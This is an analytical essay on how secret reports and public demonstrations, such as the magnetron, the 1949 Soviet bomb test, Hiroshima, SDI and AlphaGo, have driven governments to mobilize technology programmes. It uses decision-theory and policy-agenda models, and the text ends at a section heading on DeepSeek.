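The Americans learned how little progress Germany had made towards an atomic bomb only in November 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit read captured papers in Strasbourg. He was the scientific head of the Alsos mission, an intelligence team that followed the Allied armies into Europe. Mistaken fear of a German bomb had helped to start the American crash programme, but the programme did not slow down after this discovery. The government had built most of the plants by then and was still at war with Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around the end of the year because he thought the project had lost its purpose, but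 almost all his colleagues stayed.

Soviet agents sent the same MAUD report to Moscow, where it had no such effect. American officials were better placed to use it because they trusted its source and their own scientists were free to check it. Gosling points out that an ocean on each side also protected their country. Britain had produced the report but could not spare the resources for a full project while fighting for survival, and eventually sent its scientists to join the American one.

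### The cavity magnetron

In the summer of 1940, the National Defense Research Committee set up a group under Alfred Loomis, a banker and amateur physicist, to find a way to detect aircraft and ships with microwaves. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the group found that microwaves could in theory provide the range and accuracy needed, but that no existing source was powerful enough.

The British mission under Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had helped create Britain's radar defences, supplied that missing part. It secretly showed the Americans a cavity magnetron in Washington on 19 September. Over the next three weeks the two sides planned a research programme. In October they chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as its site, and by December researchers were testing a primitive radar on a roof there. Work began fourteen months before the United States entered the war.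 MIT News' *How the Tizard Mission paved the way for research at MIT* adds that Loomis provided the first money himself.

The Radiation Laboratory grew much larger during the war, and at its peak in 1945 it had about 3,500 staff and spent nearly $4 million a month, according to Lincoln Laboratory. Industry built $1.5 billion worth of radar to the Radiation Laboratory's designs, not much less than the Manhattan Project cost.

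A working device had an advantage over documents. When Bell Laboratories X-rayed the magnetron, it found eight holes where the British drawings showed six. The manufacturer had made a dozen prototypes with different numbers of holes and had not had time to correct the drawings. If the British had sent only documents, an inconsistency like this might have raised doubts about the whole story. But the Americans had already seen the tube's power, so they needed only an explanation from London.

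American scientists had been in touch with Britain's MAUD committee since the autumn of 1940, and in those months Britain gave Bush's organisation both a working magnetron and some calculations about uranium. The magnetron led to a laboratory within weeks, but the calculations had little effect until the following summer.

This favours the claim that demonstrations speed up mobilization, but the cases also differed in other ways. Microwave radar was expected to be useful within a year or two, at a time when German bombers were attacking London. Nuclear physics seemed so remote from the war that the organisers of the radar laboratory named it the "Radiation Laboratory" to make outsiders think it did nuclear research. The calculations of 1940 were also less complete than the report of July 1941.

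Existing demand also helps explain the quick American response. Loomis's group already knew what it wanted and had the authority to start work when the device arrived. A government without such a group might have recognized the magnetron's value but done nothing for months. Publicity played no part, because neither the American public nor Germany knew about the demonstration.

### The first Soviet atomic test

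The Soviet atomic test of 29 August 1949 was secret until the United States government announced it. Five days before the test, American analysts had repeated a forecast that the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953.

U.S. intelligence agencies had received better information and set it aside. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports from an engineer at a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside the nuclear industry, which needed it to extract uranium metal from ore. Analysts calculated that the shipments could support the production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

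Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had far too little uranium ore, and analysts trusted them. General Groves relied on a similar assumption. Gordin explains that Groves knew an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, but few people had ever had a reason to look for more.

The evidence that changed official opinion came from the air. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, told the Army Air Force to create a system for detecting foreign nuclear activity. By the spring of 1949 aircraft with special filters were routinely collecting dust over the North Pacific. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, traces the sequence that followed:

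| Date in 1949 | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 September | A weather plane flies from Japan to Alaska, and a Geiger counter finds radioactivity on its filters. This is the system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the first 111. |
| Following days | American and British aircraft collect more samples, and the Navy tests rainwater from Alaska and Washington. |
| 19 September | The Air Force's detection office reports a plutonium bomb, exploded between 27 and 30 August. |
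| 20 September | Outside experts, including Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, support the finding. |
| 22 September | The Air Force's chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, informs the defense secretary. |
| 23 September | Truman announces an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. |

Chemists can date debris because fission produces different radioactive isotopes in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. If two isotopes start in the ratio *R*₀ and have decay constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, their ratio after time *t* is

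*R* = *R*₀ × e^(−(*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)*t*).

Measuring *R* shows how long ago the explosion happened. Independent analysis at Los Alamos found that the material was probably no more than a month old. Although Stalin had tried to hide the demonstration, American officials could detect it themselves, without having to trust an agent or a foreign government.

President Truman knew about the first Soviet nuclear test before the public did. In a secret report of 9 September 1949, later published by Foreign Policy, the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told him about "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific. Two weeks later Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, said that the public was entitled to know as much as national security allowed. History News Network gives a more tactical reason for the announcement, that the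 White House wanted to pre-empt a triumphant Soviet one. Truman did not explain how the government knew, so the public had only his statement, while his advisers had proof.

If Burr is right about Moscow's motives, Truman had no reason to fear a Soviet announcement at that point. The Soviet leaders wanted secrecy so that the United States would not have an incentive to speed up its own nuclear programme. When they replied to Truman, they did not admit to a recent test and suggested that they had had the bomb since 1947.

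The Soviet atomic test, which Truman announced on 23 September 1949, led the United States to mobilize, though not immediately. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to begin intensive work on the hydrogen bomb, which would use a fission explosion to start nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as a fission bomb. At the end of the month the commission's scientific advisers, under Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. On 31 January 1950, 130 days after his announcement, Truman decided to proceed. He took only a few minutes to decide, after asking his advisers whether the Soviets could build such a weapon.

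The debris probably mattered more than the announcement in starting this debate. Strauss and the military leaders who wanted the weapon had access to the secret evidence. So did the congressional committee on atomic energy, which also pressed Truman hard and which the law required the commission to keep fully informed. All of them could have made the same case if Truman had said nothing in September. In a closed hearing in October, Hillenkoetter tried to defend the CIA's forecast to the committee as wrong by only "a few months".

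Publicity became important later, after Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned work on a superbomb on television on 1 November and newspapers took up the subject. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who opposed a rushed decision, wrote in his diary that Truman said on 31 January that the excitement since Johnson's remark had left him no real alternative. Truman may have been offering Lilienthal a polite excuse, since he had shown little sign of wanting to refuse. Still, his comment suggests that proof of the Soviet test put the hydrogen bomb on the agenda, and publicity made it harder for him to delay or decline.

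The Soviet atomic test led Truman to commit the United States to the hydrogen bomb, a more powerful weapon that nobody had demonstrated. The United States already had atomic bombs, and the Soviet test gave no evidence that a hydrogen bomb would work. American scientists did not have a workable design until 1951. The test influenced Truman by changing his view of Soviet ability and of how long the American lead would last. In March 1950, after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs had revealed the extent of Soviet espionage, he gave the hydrogen bomb the highest urgency.

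The Soviet atomic test of 1949 was not enough to bring about the wider military response. Burr counts the test among the causes of NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950 that called for much higher military spending, but Truman did not approve the increase until after North Korea invaded South Korea that June.

### Reagan's speech and China's 863 Programme

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to develop a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme was named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and critics nicknamed it Star Wars. Reagan showed no device and did not claim to have one. His speech was weaker evidence of capability than the Soviet missile announcement of 1957, which reported a test.

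Some accounts credit the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) with prompting China's 863 Programme, a national plan for advanced technology research. On 3 March 1986, four senior weapons scientists, veterans of the country's missile and space projects, wrote privately to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. Deng endorsed their proposal two days later. The government launched the programme in November, naming it after the year and month of the letter. RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009) calls this China's "Sputnik moment".

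People close to the proposal were clearly thinking about SDI, and the best evidence for a link is a meeting held eight months before the scientists' letter. According to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021), space officials and scientists met in July 1985 to discuss a possible space station, and they also discussed how China might respond to SDI. The 863 Programme later included lasers and space technology, and its space section aimed at large rockets and a space station. The letter also mentioned high-technology programmes on both sides of the Iron Curtain.

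The missile shield was not necessarily the main cause of China's 863 Program. RealClearWorld describes the letter as a warning that decades of concentration on weapons had crippled civilian science, and the letter asked the government to put civilian interests first. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* cites a global technological revolution and competition in general. Nearly a third of the money eventually went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology, which would be an unusual response to a missile shield.

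The Chinese government had also been preparing such a policy since 1983. In October of that year the premier, Zhao Ziyang, told officials that China should take advantage of a "New Technological Revolution". He drew on *The Third Wave*, in which the American futurist Alvin Toffler argued that computers and other new technologies would replace industrial society. Zhao set up research groups, and the idea entered official economic policy in 1984. Deng's note on the scientists' letter assigned the work to Zhao. After Zhao lost power in 1989 for opposing martial law, published versions of the note left out his name, which made the programme look more like a sudden decision by Deng.

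SDI therefore probably gave the proposal some urgency and helped to justify its military parts, but a programme of this type was likely even without it. The letter came almost three years after the speech, which also weakens the comparison with Sputnik. The response was also not a crash programme, since the government planned to spend 10 billion yuan, a little under $3 billion at the official exchange rate, on seven broad fields over many years. Zhao contrasted the programme with China's earlier nuclear and missile projects, in which everyone could concentrate on a few definite goals.

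The letter to Deng is a better example of a secret report that worked. The scientists who wrote it had built China's strategic weapons, so Deng had good reason to trust them, and they were recommending something his premier already wanted. Flerov had neither advantage when he wrote to Stalin in 1942.

### Britain after Hiroshima

British ministers were already convinced before Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work, because their scientists had made the case in 1941 and had worked on the Manhattan Project. Britain saw the same public demonstration as the Soviet Union, but its government did not formally decide to build a bomb until 8 January 1947, 17 months after Hiroshima. Stalin had ordered a crash programme two weeks after the bombing.

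Britain's response to Hiroshima began more than a year before January 1947, when a committee of ministers formally authorised work on an atomic bomb. Clement Attlee's government announced an atomic research centre in the autumn of 1945. In December, about four months after Hiroshima, ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium, which would give them the option of a weapon. The Air Staff asked for an atomic bomb in August 1946.

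Britain had less reason than the Soviet Union to hurry, since the United States, which had a monopoly on the bomb, was its ally. The British government also expected the Americans to keep sharing their atomic knowledge, as they had under wartime agreements. In August 1946 the McMahon Act barred the United States from sharing most of that knowledge with any other country. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues that October that he did not want a successor to be talked to by an American secretary of state as he had been. The wording may not be exact, since an official who was present recalled it later, but the remark suggests that Bevin wanted the bomb as much for influence with the United States as for defence against the Soviet Union.

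The loss of American help came closer to the January decision than Hiroshima did, but it cannot explain the plutonium reactor, which ministers had approved eight months before the Act. A shortage of money probably explains why they moved in stages. Britain was living on an American loan and rebuilding its cities and exports, and some economic ministers objected to the cost. The programme grew steadily, but Attlee did not put it ahead of the recovery, and the first British test took place only in October 1952.

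Public pressure explains very little about the British and Soviet atomic bomb programs. Attlee kept the decision to build a bomb from most of his cabinet, and Parliament learned of it in May 1948 from a brief answer to a question. Stalin's decree on the Soviet program was also secret. Hiroshima was a very public demonstration, but both governments responded to it without having to satisfy voters.

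### The completed table

Adding these cases to the two-by-two table, along with those from the Soviet, German and American histories, gives the following result:

| | Report | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | MAUD in the United States, 1941: crash programme after 14 months. Missile assessments, 1955: near-crash programme within the year. Soviet espionage, 1941–45, and German assessments, 1942: exploratory programmes. American satellite forecasts, 1954–57: a small programme. The letter to Deng, 1986: a long-term research programme. | Magnetron, 1940: a new laboratory within about three months. Debris from the Soviet test, 1949: hydrogen bomb decision after five months, with publicity playing a part by then. |
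| **Public** | Soviet ICBM announcement, 1957: attention. Reagan's speech, 1983: at most a contribution to the 863 Programme. | Hiroshima, 1945: Soviet crash programme after two weeks; British weapon decision after 17 months. Sputnik, 1957: larger budgets and new agencies. Gagarin's flight, 1961: the Apollo crash programme after six weeks. |

The missile decision of 1955, like the Manhattan Project, is a counter-example to the strong form of the claim, that a public demonstration is necessary for a crash programme. A demonstration is not sufficient either, since Britain did not begin a crash programme after Hiroshima and the United States did not begin one immediately after Sputnik.

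The claim holds in the Soviet case if it is limited to governments that doubt their secret reports, but most of the other governments in the table hesitated for different reasons. Eisenhower and the German army already accepted that the technology was possible, so they would have learned little about its feasibility from a demonstration.

The weak form of the claim holds up better. In these cases, the response to reports ranged from a committee hearing to the Manhattan Project, while every demonstration led to at least a substantial programme somewhere. The comparison between radar and uranium in 1940 gives the most direct support, because the ally and the American officials were largely the same in both. The cases cannot provide a reliable estimate of the size of the effect, because they were all chosen for their interest.

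Proof also seems to have mattered more than publicity. The magnetron and the Soviet debris persuaded officials in secret, whereas the two public claims without proof achieved little. That comparison rests on only four cases, and publicity had entered the hydrogen bomb debate before Truman made his decision. Where secret reports led to something close to a crash programme, American scientists had checked the main technical claims for themselves, and officials expected the weapon to arrive soon enough to matter. By the end of 1942 Kurchatov had checked the claims for Stalin, but Stalin did not expect a bomb soon enough to matter.

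## Why publicity or proof might matter

Proof and publicity could each move a government in two ways. Proof may overcome a leader's distrust of a report (credibility) or remove the risk of paying for something impossible (feasibility). Publicity may make it harder for him to do nothing (common knowledge) or give advocates of an existing plan a chance to promote it (agenda-setting). A leader who is already convinced should respond to publicity but not to more proof.

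### Credibility

An agent's report may be mistaken, or an enemy may have planted it. An explosion that a government detects with its own instruments is much harder to fake. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much this difference should matter. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes tests of the rule that the CIA sponsored and in which he took part as an analyst. He writes it as

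*R* = *P* × *L*,

where *P* is the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence and *R* is the odds afterwards. *L* is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is coming, *L* is 2.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that an atomic bomb is feasible, and will start a crash programme only if that chance reaches 30%. A report then arrives that is three times as likely if the bomb is feasible as if it is not.

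| Evidence | Odds that the bomb is feasible | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report, *L* = 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| A second, independent report, *L* = 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Or a second report from the same suspect source, *L* = 1.1 | 11 to 30 | 27% |
| Or an explosion and no reports, *L* = 1,000 | 111 to 1 | 99% |

After one report, the leader more than doubles his estimate but still does not start the programme. An outsider might conclude that he ignored the report.

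The second report from the same source adds little because a single deception could account for both. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the enemy controls the source and would send the same reports whether or not a bomb could be built. An honest source always reports that a bomb is feasible when it is, and wrongly reports this 5% of the time when it isn't. If a bomb is impossible, the chance of seeing the first report is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about a third, so *L* is about 3. Further reports can rule out honest mistakes but not the deception, so however many the source sends, the combined ratio never exceeds 1/0.30, or 3.3, and the leader's estimate never exceeds 27%.

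If a physicist repeats the calculations in intelligence documents, a leader's confidence in them need not be limited by trust in whoever sent them. Compton's panel did this for Roosevelt and Kurchatov did it for Stalin, although Stalin then had to trust Kurchatov.

Zlotnick noticed that an analyst's opinion of a source also depends on what he already believes. In 1962 Cuban refugees said they had seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish had a reason to doubt the refugees, so his low estimate led him to discount evidence that could have raised it. Genuine evidence can also be uninformative. If analysts already expect a large country to threaten its neighbour, troops at the border are almost as likely if the country is bluffing as if it plans to invade, so *L* is close to 1. CIA analysts had a similar difficulty before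 Sputnik because preparations for a satellite looked much like preparations for a missile test.

If demonstrations matter because they are credible, they should matter most to a leader who distrusts his sources and has nobody to check them. Beria in 1941 fits this well. News of a demonstration should also fail to convince people who cannot verify it, as happened at Farm Hall, where Heisenberg rejected the first radio bulletin about Hiroshima. But credibility cannot explain why Eisenhower did more about satellites after Sputnik, since he had already accepted that the Soviets could launch one.

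### Why leaders disregard good warnings

The arithmetic assumes that a leader gives each report its proper weight. Research on surprise attacks suggests that leaders often do not, though scholars disagree about whether the leaders or the reports are mainly at fault.

Much of this research began with Pearl Harbor. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the United States could read top-secret Japanese codes and predict most of Japan's diplomatic moves, yet still be unprepared. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, analysts had evidence that Japan might attack Pearl Harbor, but also evidence pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Wohlstetter called this mass of conflicting information "noise". Earlier false alarms had made the country less alert, and planners could not believe that Japan would start a war it had no hope of winning.

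Wohlstetter treated this as a problem for decision-makers as well as analysts. In a later essay comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis, she wrote that warning was inseparable from decision. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes this remark alongside the economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to her book, in which he wrote that people fail to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which is usually too late. The article's own example is United Flight 93 on 11 September 2001, whose passengers and crew acted after learning from the crashes of other hijacked planes that this was not an ordinary hijacking.

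Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that major intelligence failures come mainly from leaders' psychology, and that authorities often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He expected little from remedies such as appointing a devil's advocate or reorganising the agencies, because some demand more time than leaders have and others solve one problem but create another. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the paradox that accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. Those signals are weaker evidence against leaders than they seem. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick them out, but the leader also had inaccurate signals that looked just as good.

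The political scientist Erik Dahl tried to avoid this bias by comparing failures with successes. He concluded that success requires precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen to it, according to START, a research consortium on terrorism. His central comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later, when the American navy ambushed a Japanese fleet. Reviewers describe the comparison differently. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, analysts had presented the relevant information before both battles, and the difference was that Admiral Chester Nimitz was receptive before Midway. Air University Press instead emphasises that tactical intelligence was lacking before Pearl Harbor and specific before Midway, though it also mentions that commanders reacted poorly in 1941. Dahl put more of the blame for the terrorist attacks he studied, including those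 of 11 September, on a lack of specific intelligence.

Dahl's finding needs adjusting before it applies to new technologies. An admiral who learns the date of an attack can move his ships in time, but a government that learns the date of a rival's first bomb test cannot build its own bomb in a month. It has to act years ahead, on strategic warning, which is the type leaders resist most. According to lecture notes from TAU OpenCourseWare, policymakers often ignore strategic warning when it requires them to commit major resources. For a technology, specific intelligence would mean a design, a cost and a completion date. In two cases, leaders' receptivity mattered more than this kind of detail. Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed design by June 1945, but the Soviet programme stayed small. Eisenhower had no proof of a Soviet missile warhead in 1955, but he still gave the American missile top priority.

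Receptivity is hard to test as an explanation, however, because it is easy to call a leader receptive just because he acted. A fair test needs evidence from before the warning. The magnetron case provides some, since Loomis's group had identified a powerful microwave source as the missing part before the British arrived with one.

Waiting can also be the right decision. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that applies decision theory to Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must alert a leader now or wait for more information. Her choice depends partly on whether the signals are independent or correlated, as in the example of the two reports. A leader choosing a technology programme faces a similar choice and must also consider the consequences of a mistake.

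### Feasibility

An existence proof shows that something can be built, because somebody has already built it. A credible report that a rival has a programme doesn't show this, since the programme may fail. The Americans were right that Germany had a uranium project, for example, but it never produced a bomb.

The threshold of 30% in the earlier example can come from a simple comparison of cost and benefit. Let a successful programme be worth *V*, let it cost *C*, and let *p* be the probability that the technology is feasible. If the government must pay everything in advance, the expected gain is

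*pV* − *C*,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *C*/*V*. With *V* = 100 and *C* = 30, the government breaks even at 30%. At 25% it expects to lose 5. After an existence proof *p* is 1, and it expects to gain 70.

Suppose that an exploratory programme costing 3 can settle whether the technology works, and that the government pays the other 30 only if it does. The expected gain becomes *p*(*V* − *C*) − 3. At 25% this is 0.25 × 70 − 3, or 14.5, and exploring is worthwhile at any probability above about 4%. A belief too weak to justify a crash programme can therefore easily justify an exploratory one. Stalin's order of 1942 and Roosevelt's first steps in 1941 both look sensible by this calculation. A small response to a secret report thus does not show that a leader disbelieved it or acted irrationally.

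The atomic bomb did not neatly fit the pattern of a demonstration triggering mobilization, because most of the spending had to come before the test. Hiroshima was valuable to later governments because it showed them that the bomb worked, and the Americans had already paid for that proof.

After an existence proof, a government still does not know whether it can build the device in time or how much it wants one. If *q* is the probability that the government succeeds in time, given that the technology is feasible, it should act when *pqV* exceeds *C*. If *p* is already 1 but *q* is only 0.2, the programme has an expected value of 20 and costs 30, and another demonstration would not change the decision. The German army was in roughly this position in 1942, because it thought a bomb was possible but not in time for the war. Eisenhower had little doubt that a satellite was feasible and could be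 built in time, but he set *V* low.

A rival's success can also raise *V*, as the Soviet test of 1949 did for the American hydrogen bomb. Hiroshima probably raised both *p* and *V* for Stalin. The calculation cannot separate these effects, because either could have brought him past the threshold.

If the feasibility argument is right, governments that doubt a technology and can afford to copy it will respond strongly to proof that it works, whether or not the public knows, and will prefer the proven design. Soviet scientists did copy the American plutonium bomb, although they could do so only because spies had supplied the details.

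### Common knowledge and the cost of inaction

The political scientist Michael Chwe has studied what changes when people know that others have received the same information. His *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* describes a radio soap opera that influenced listeners only when they heard it over a village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The programme was the same, but at a meeting each listener knew that the neighbours had heard it too.

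Common knowledge matters when people want to act only if others will. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* applies Chwe's argument to a president's inauguration, where the shared audience helps legitimize the new president's authority.

Opposition to a president can work in the same way. Imagine a hundred members of Congress who each think the missile programme is too slow, but will attack a popular president only if most of the others join in. All staying silent and all speaking out are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no member gains by changing course alone. If the CIA briefs the members separately, each knows about the Soviet rocket but not what the others know, and the silence can continue. After a satellite passes overhead and every newspaper reports it, each can expect the others to speak out. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) points out that people never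 achieve complete common knowledge in practice and instead rely on approximations, such as gathering a group and having its members declare their intentions face to face. Front-page news may also be a close enough approximation.

A leader who does nothing now pays a political price, *K*. He should act when *pV* − *C* is greater than −*K*, which gives a threshold of

(*C* − *K*)/*V*.

With the earlier values and *K* = 15, the threshold falls from 30% to 15%. The leader who saw a 25% chance that the technology was feasible now acts, though he has learned nothing new about it. His country still expects to lose 5 on the programme, but he accepts that loss to avoid a personal loss of 15. Publicity can produce mobilization that the evidence does not justify.

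Eisenhower's behaviour after Sputnik fits this account fairly well, since he changed course as criticism from Congress and the press grew. But his beliefs also changed somewhat, because his officials had learned something about Soviet rocketry. Political pressure also had limits. In the illustration, a programme costing 60 would need a probability of 45% even with the penalty for inaction. Eisenhower similarly refused most of the Gaither committee's $44 billion plan.

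Stalin faced no opposition party, free press or election, so *K* was close to zero at home and his threshold should not have moved. Yet he ordered a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima, much faster than Eisenhower changed course. Domestic publicity cannot explain this, so the main cause must be a change in his beliefs or in the bomb's value to him. Comparing the two men on speed alone is unfair, because Stalin could give orders without asking a legislature for money.

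Stalin had an audience abroad. Every government knew that only the United States had the bomb, and knew that the others knew it. If Holloway is right that Stalin feared American pressure over the peace settlement, this shared knowledge made the monopoly more useful to Washington and more dangerous to him. A secret American bomb could have destroyed a Soviet city, but it could have strengthened Washington's position in a negotiation only if the other side knew about it.

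### Policy windows and focusing events

A leader under pressure to act still needs a proposal to act on. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), an influential account of how governments make decisions, the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams of activity that run largely separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three come together in a "window of opportunity".

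Kingdon borrowed part of this from the garbage-can model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and people circulate until a decision brings them together. In passages reproduced in University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, he describes people who promote solutions to keep their jobs or expand their units, and who may have had no particular problem in mind. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that advocates may have to prepare a solution before a problem attracts attention, because policymakers often turn to something else before anyone can design one. Many policy windows open, but most close unused. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that the strongest proposals are thoroughly worked out, technically viable and easy to implement.

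Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that draws attention to a problem. His definition was loose, and Thomas Birkland tightened it in 1997 so that researchers could measure such events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out his criteria. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm, or suggests future harm, to a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event almost simultaneously. Birkland added "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will attract.

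Birkland compared the severity and scope of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and tracked the response to them in the news and in Congress. Many disasters drew a burst of attention and led to little else. The response depended heavily on whether an organised group of experts or advocates was ready to use the event. Earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and could turn discussion towards prevention, whereas discussion after hurricanes was mostly about relief. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract enormous attention in the United States but seldom change policy, because rival groups promote many competing accounts of the problem.

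DeLeo and colleagues used COVID-19 to test the concept. They counted mentions of new diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times over 103 quarters, beginning in 1995, and modelled both counts against the number of cases. They concluded that an increase of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with almost 70% more entries in the Congressional Record. That figure may be too low, because models of this type normally use a logarithmic scale, on which their coefficient of 0.706 means that entries about doubled (*e*^0.706 ≈ 2). Either way the effect was large, although they had only nine months of pandemic data.

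Yet COVID-19 met few of Birkland's criteria. It spread worldwide over weeks, and American health officials knew about it at least a week before most of the public. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. The laws paid for relief, testing and treatment, but none reorganised the government to prevent another pandemic. Even an event that isn't sudden can therefore prompt heavy spending without much reform.

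Sputnik matches the criteria better. It was sudden and rare, it suggested future harm, and officials learned of the launch at about the same time as everyone else. Birkland (2009) writes that disasters and mass-casualty attacks create domestic pressure to "do something". Sputnik killed nobody but created similar pressure.

In two cases, the programme that followed a demonstration had already been proposed. The Army had offered a satellite launcher in 1955, and after Sputnik 2 it got permission to prepare one. Kurchatov had proposed a special committee on uranium in November 1942, and Stalin created one in August 1945. Kingdon developed his theory from American politics, but advisers to a dictator evidently need prepared plans too. The fate of the Gaither committee's plan shows that preparation is not enough.

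DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that single events seldom open a window for policy change, and that governments more often respond to accumulated experience. The American space programme follows this pattern. Eisenhower turned to the Army's rocket after the second Sputnik, and Kennedy committed to a moon landing after Gagarin's flight, another Soviet first. Hiroshima fits less well, since Stalin acted within two weeks of the bombing. But he had already received four years of secret reports, which may have served as the accumulated experience.

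The theory of policy windows is hard to test, because one can always say afterwards that a window was open if a policy passed and closed if it did not. Its claim that events select among existing proposals is easier to test. If it is right, historians should find the main parts of a programme in documents written before the event. A programme designed from scratch in the weeks after the event would count against it.

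### What each kind of event supports

The four kinds of event in the table of historical cases support different explanations:

| Event | Explanation it best supports | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret report** | Credibility | MAUD and the 1955 missile assessments led to large programmes after American scientists had checked the main claims. Beria distrusted the same British findings. |
| **Secret demonstration** | Feasibility for the magnetron; credibility for the 1949 debris | The magnetron filled a known technical gap. The debris overturned a forecast that had put the Soviet bomb years away. |
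| **Public report** | Agenda-setting, weakly | Reagan's speech may have helped Chinese scientists promote a policy already in preparation. |
| **Public demonstration** | Feasibility in Moscow after Hiroshima; common knowledge and agenda-setting in Washington after Sputnik and Gagarin | Stalin had no domestic critics to satisfy. American leaders changed course under political pressure, and several plans were ready. |

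The Soviet missile announcement of August 1957 was public but drew only attention. This is consistent with the common-knowledge argument, because everyone knew only that Moscow had made a claim. Officials could question the claim without looking foolish, and Brucker did. Publicity makes inaction harder to defend only if people believe what they hear, so the political explanation depends partly on credibility.

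Public demonstrations are the hardest trigger to interpret because they provide proof and publicity together. Comparing governments helps somewhat. Britain was already convinced that an atomic bomb was feasible, so its slower response to Hiroshima is consistent with the argument that demonstrations matter as proof, although its American alliance and shortage of money could also explain the delay. Gagarin's flight is the clearest evidence that publicity creates political pressure to act, because American engineers learned little from it, but the Bay of Pigs had given Kennedy a separate reason to want a success.

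## How governments have responded to AI events

Companies caused most of the AI events that have alarmed governments over the past decade. A company chooses what to show, to whom and when, and it may win customers or investors by causing alarm. Some demonstrations are easier to check than a distant bomb test, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open model. Others reach only a few users, and everyone else has to rely on what those users report.

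A government can respond to an AI event by developing AI faster, by controlling how companies build and use it, or by restricting who has access to it. Only faster development counts as mobilization, although safety rules and export limits may take up as much of a president's time. If the government had already planned a response before the event, that response is weak evidence of the event's influence.

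### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Tens of millions of people in China watched the match. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. On 20 July China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment.

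The plan came less than eight weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, which is very little time to draft a national strategy covering research, industry and ethics. The State Council had listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, before either match. Four government departments then issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, two months after Lee Sedol lost. Lee's match may have sped up this work and helped its supporters, but Ke's came too late to explain much of the plan.

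AlphaGo proved that a machine could beat the best human players at Go. The link between that result and national power was much less direct than the link between a satellite launcher and a missile. American officials also saw the matches, and the Obama administration responded with public workshops and two reports on AI's future.

China's response was also smaller than commonly believed. In early 2025, the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about whether China was racing to build AGI. The Skeptic points out that China spent only about $300 million on its AI "megaproject", which funded dozens of small research projects. The government's priorities at the time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. China's response was an exploratory programme by the grades used for the atomic projects.

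### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

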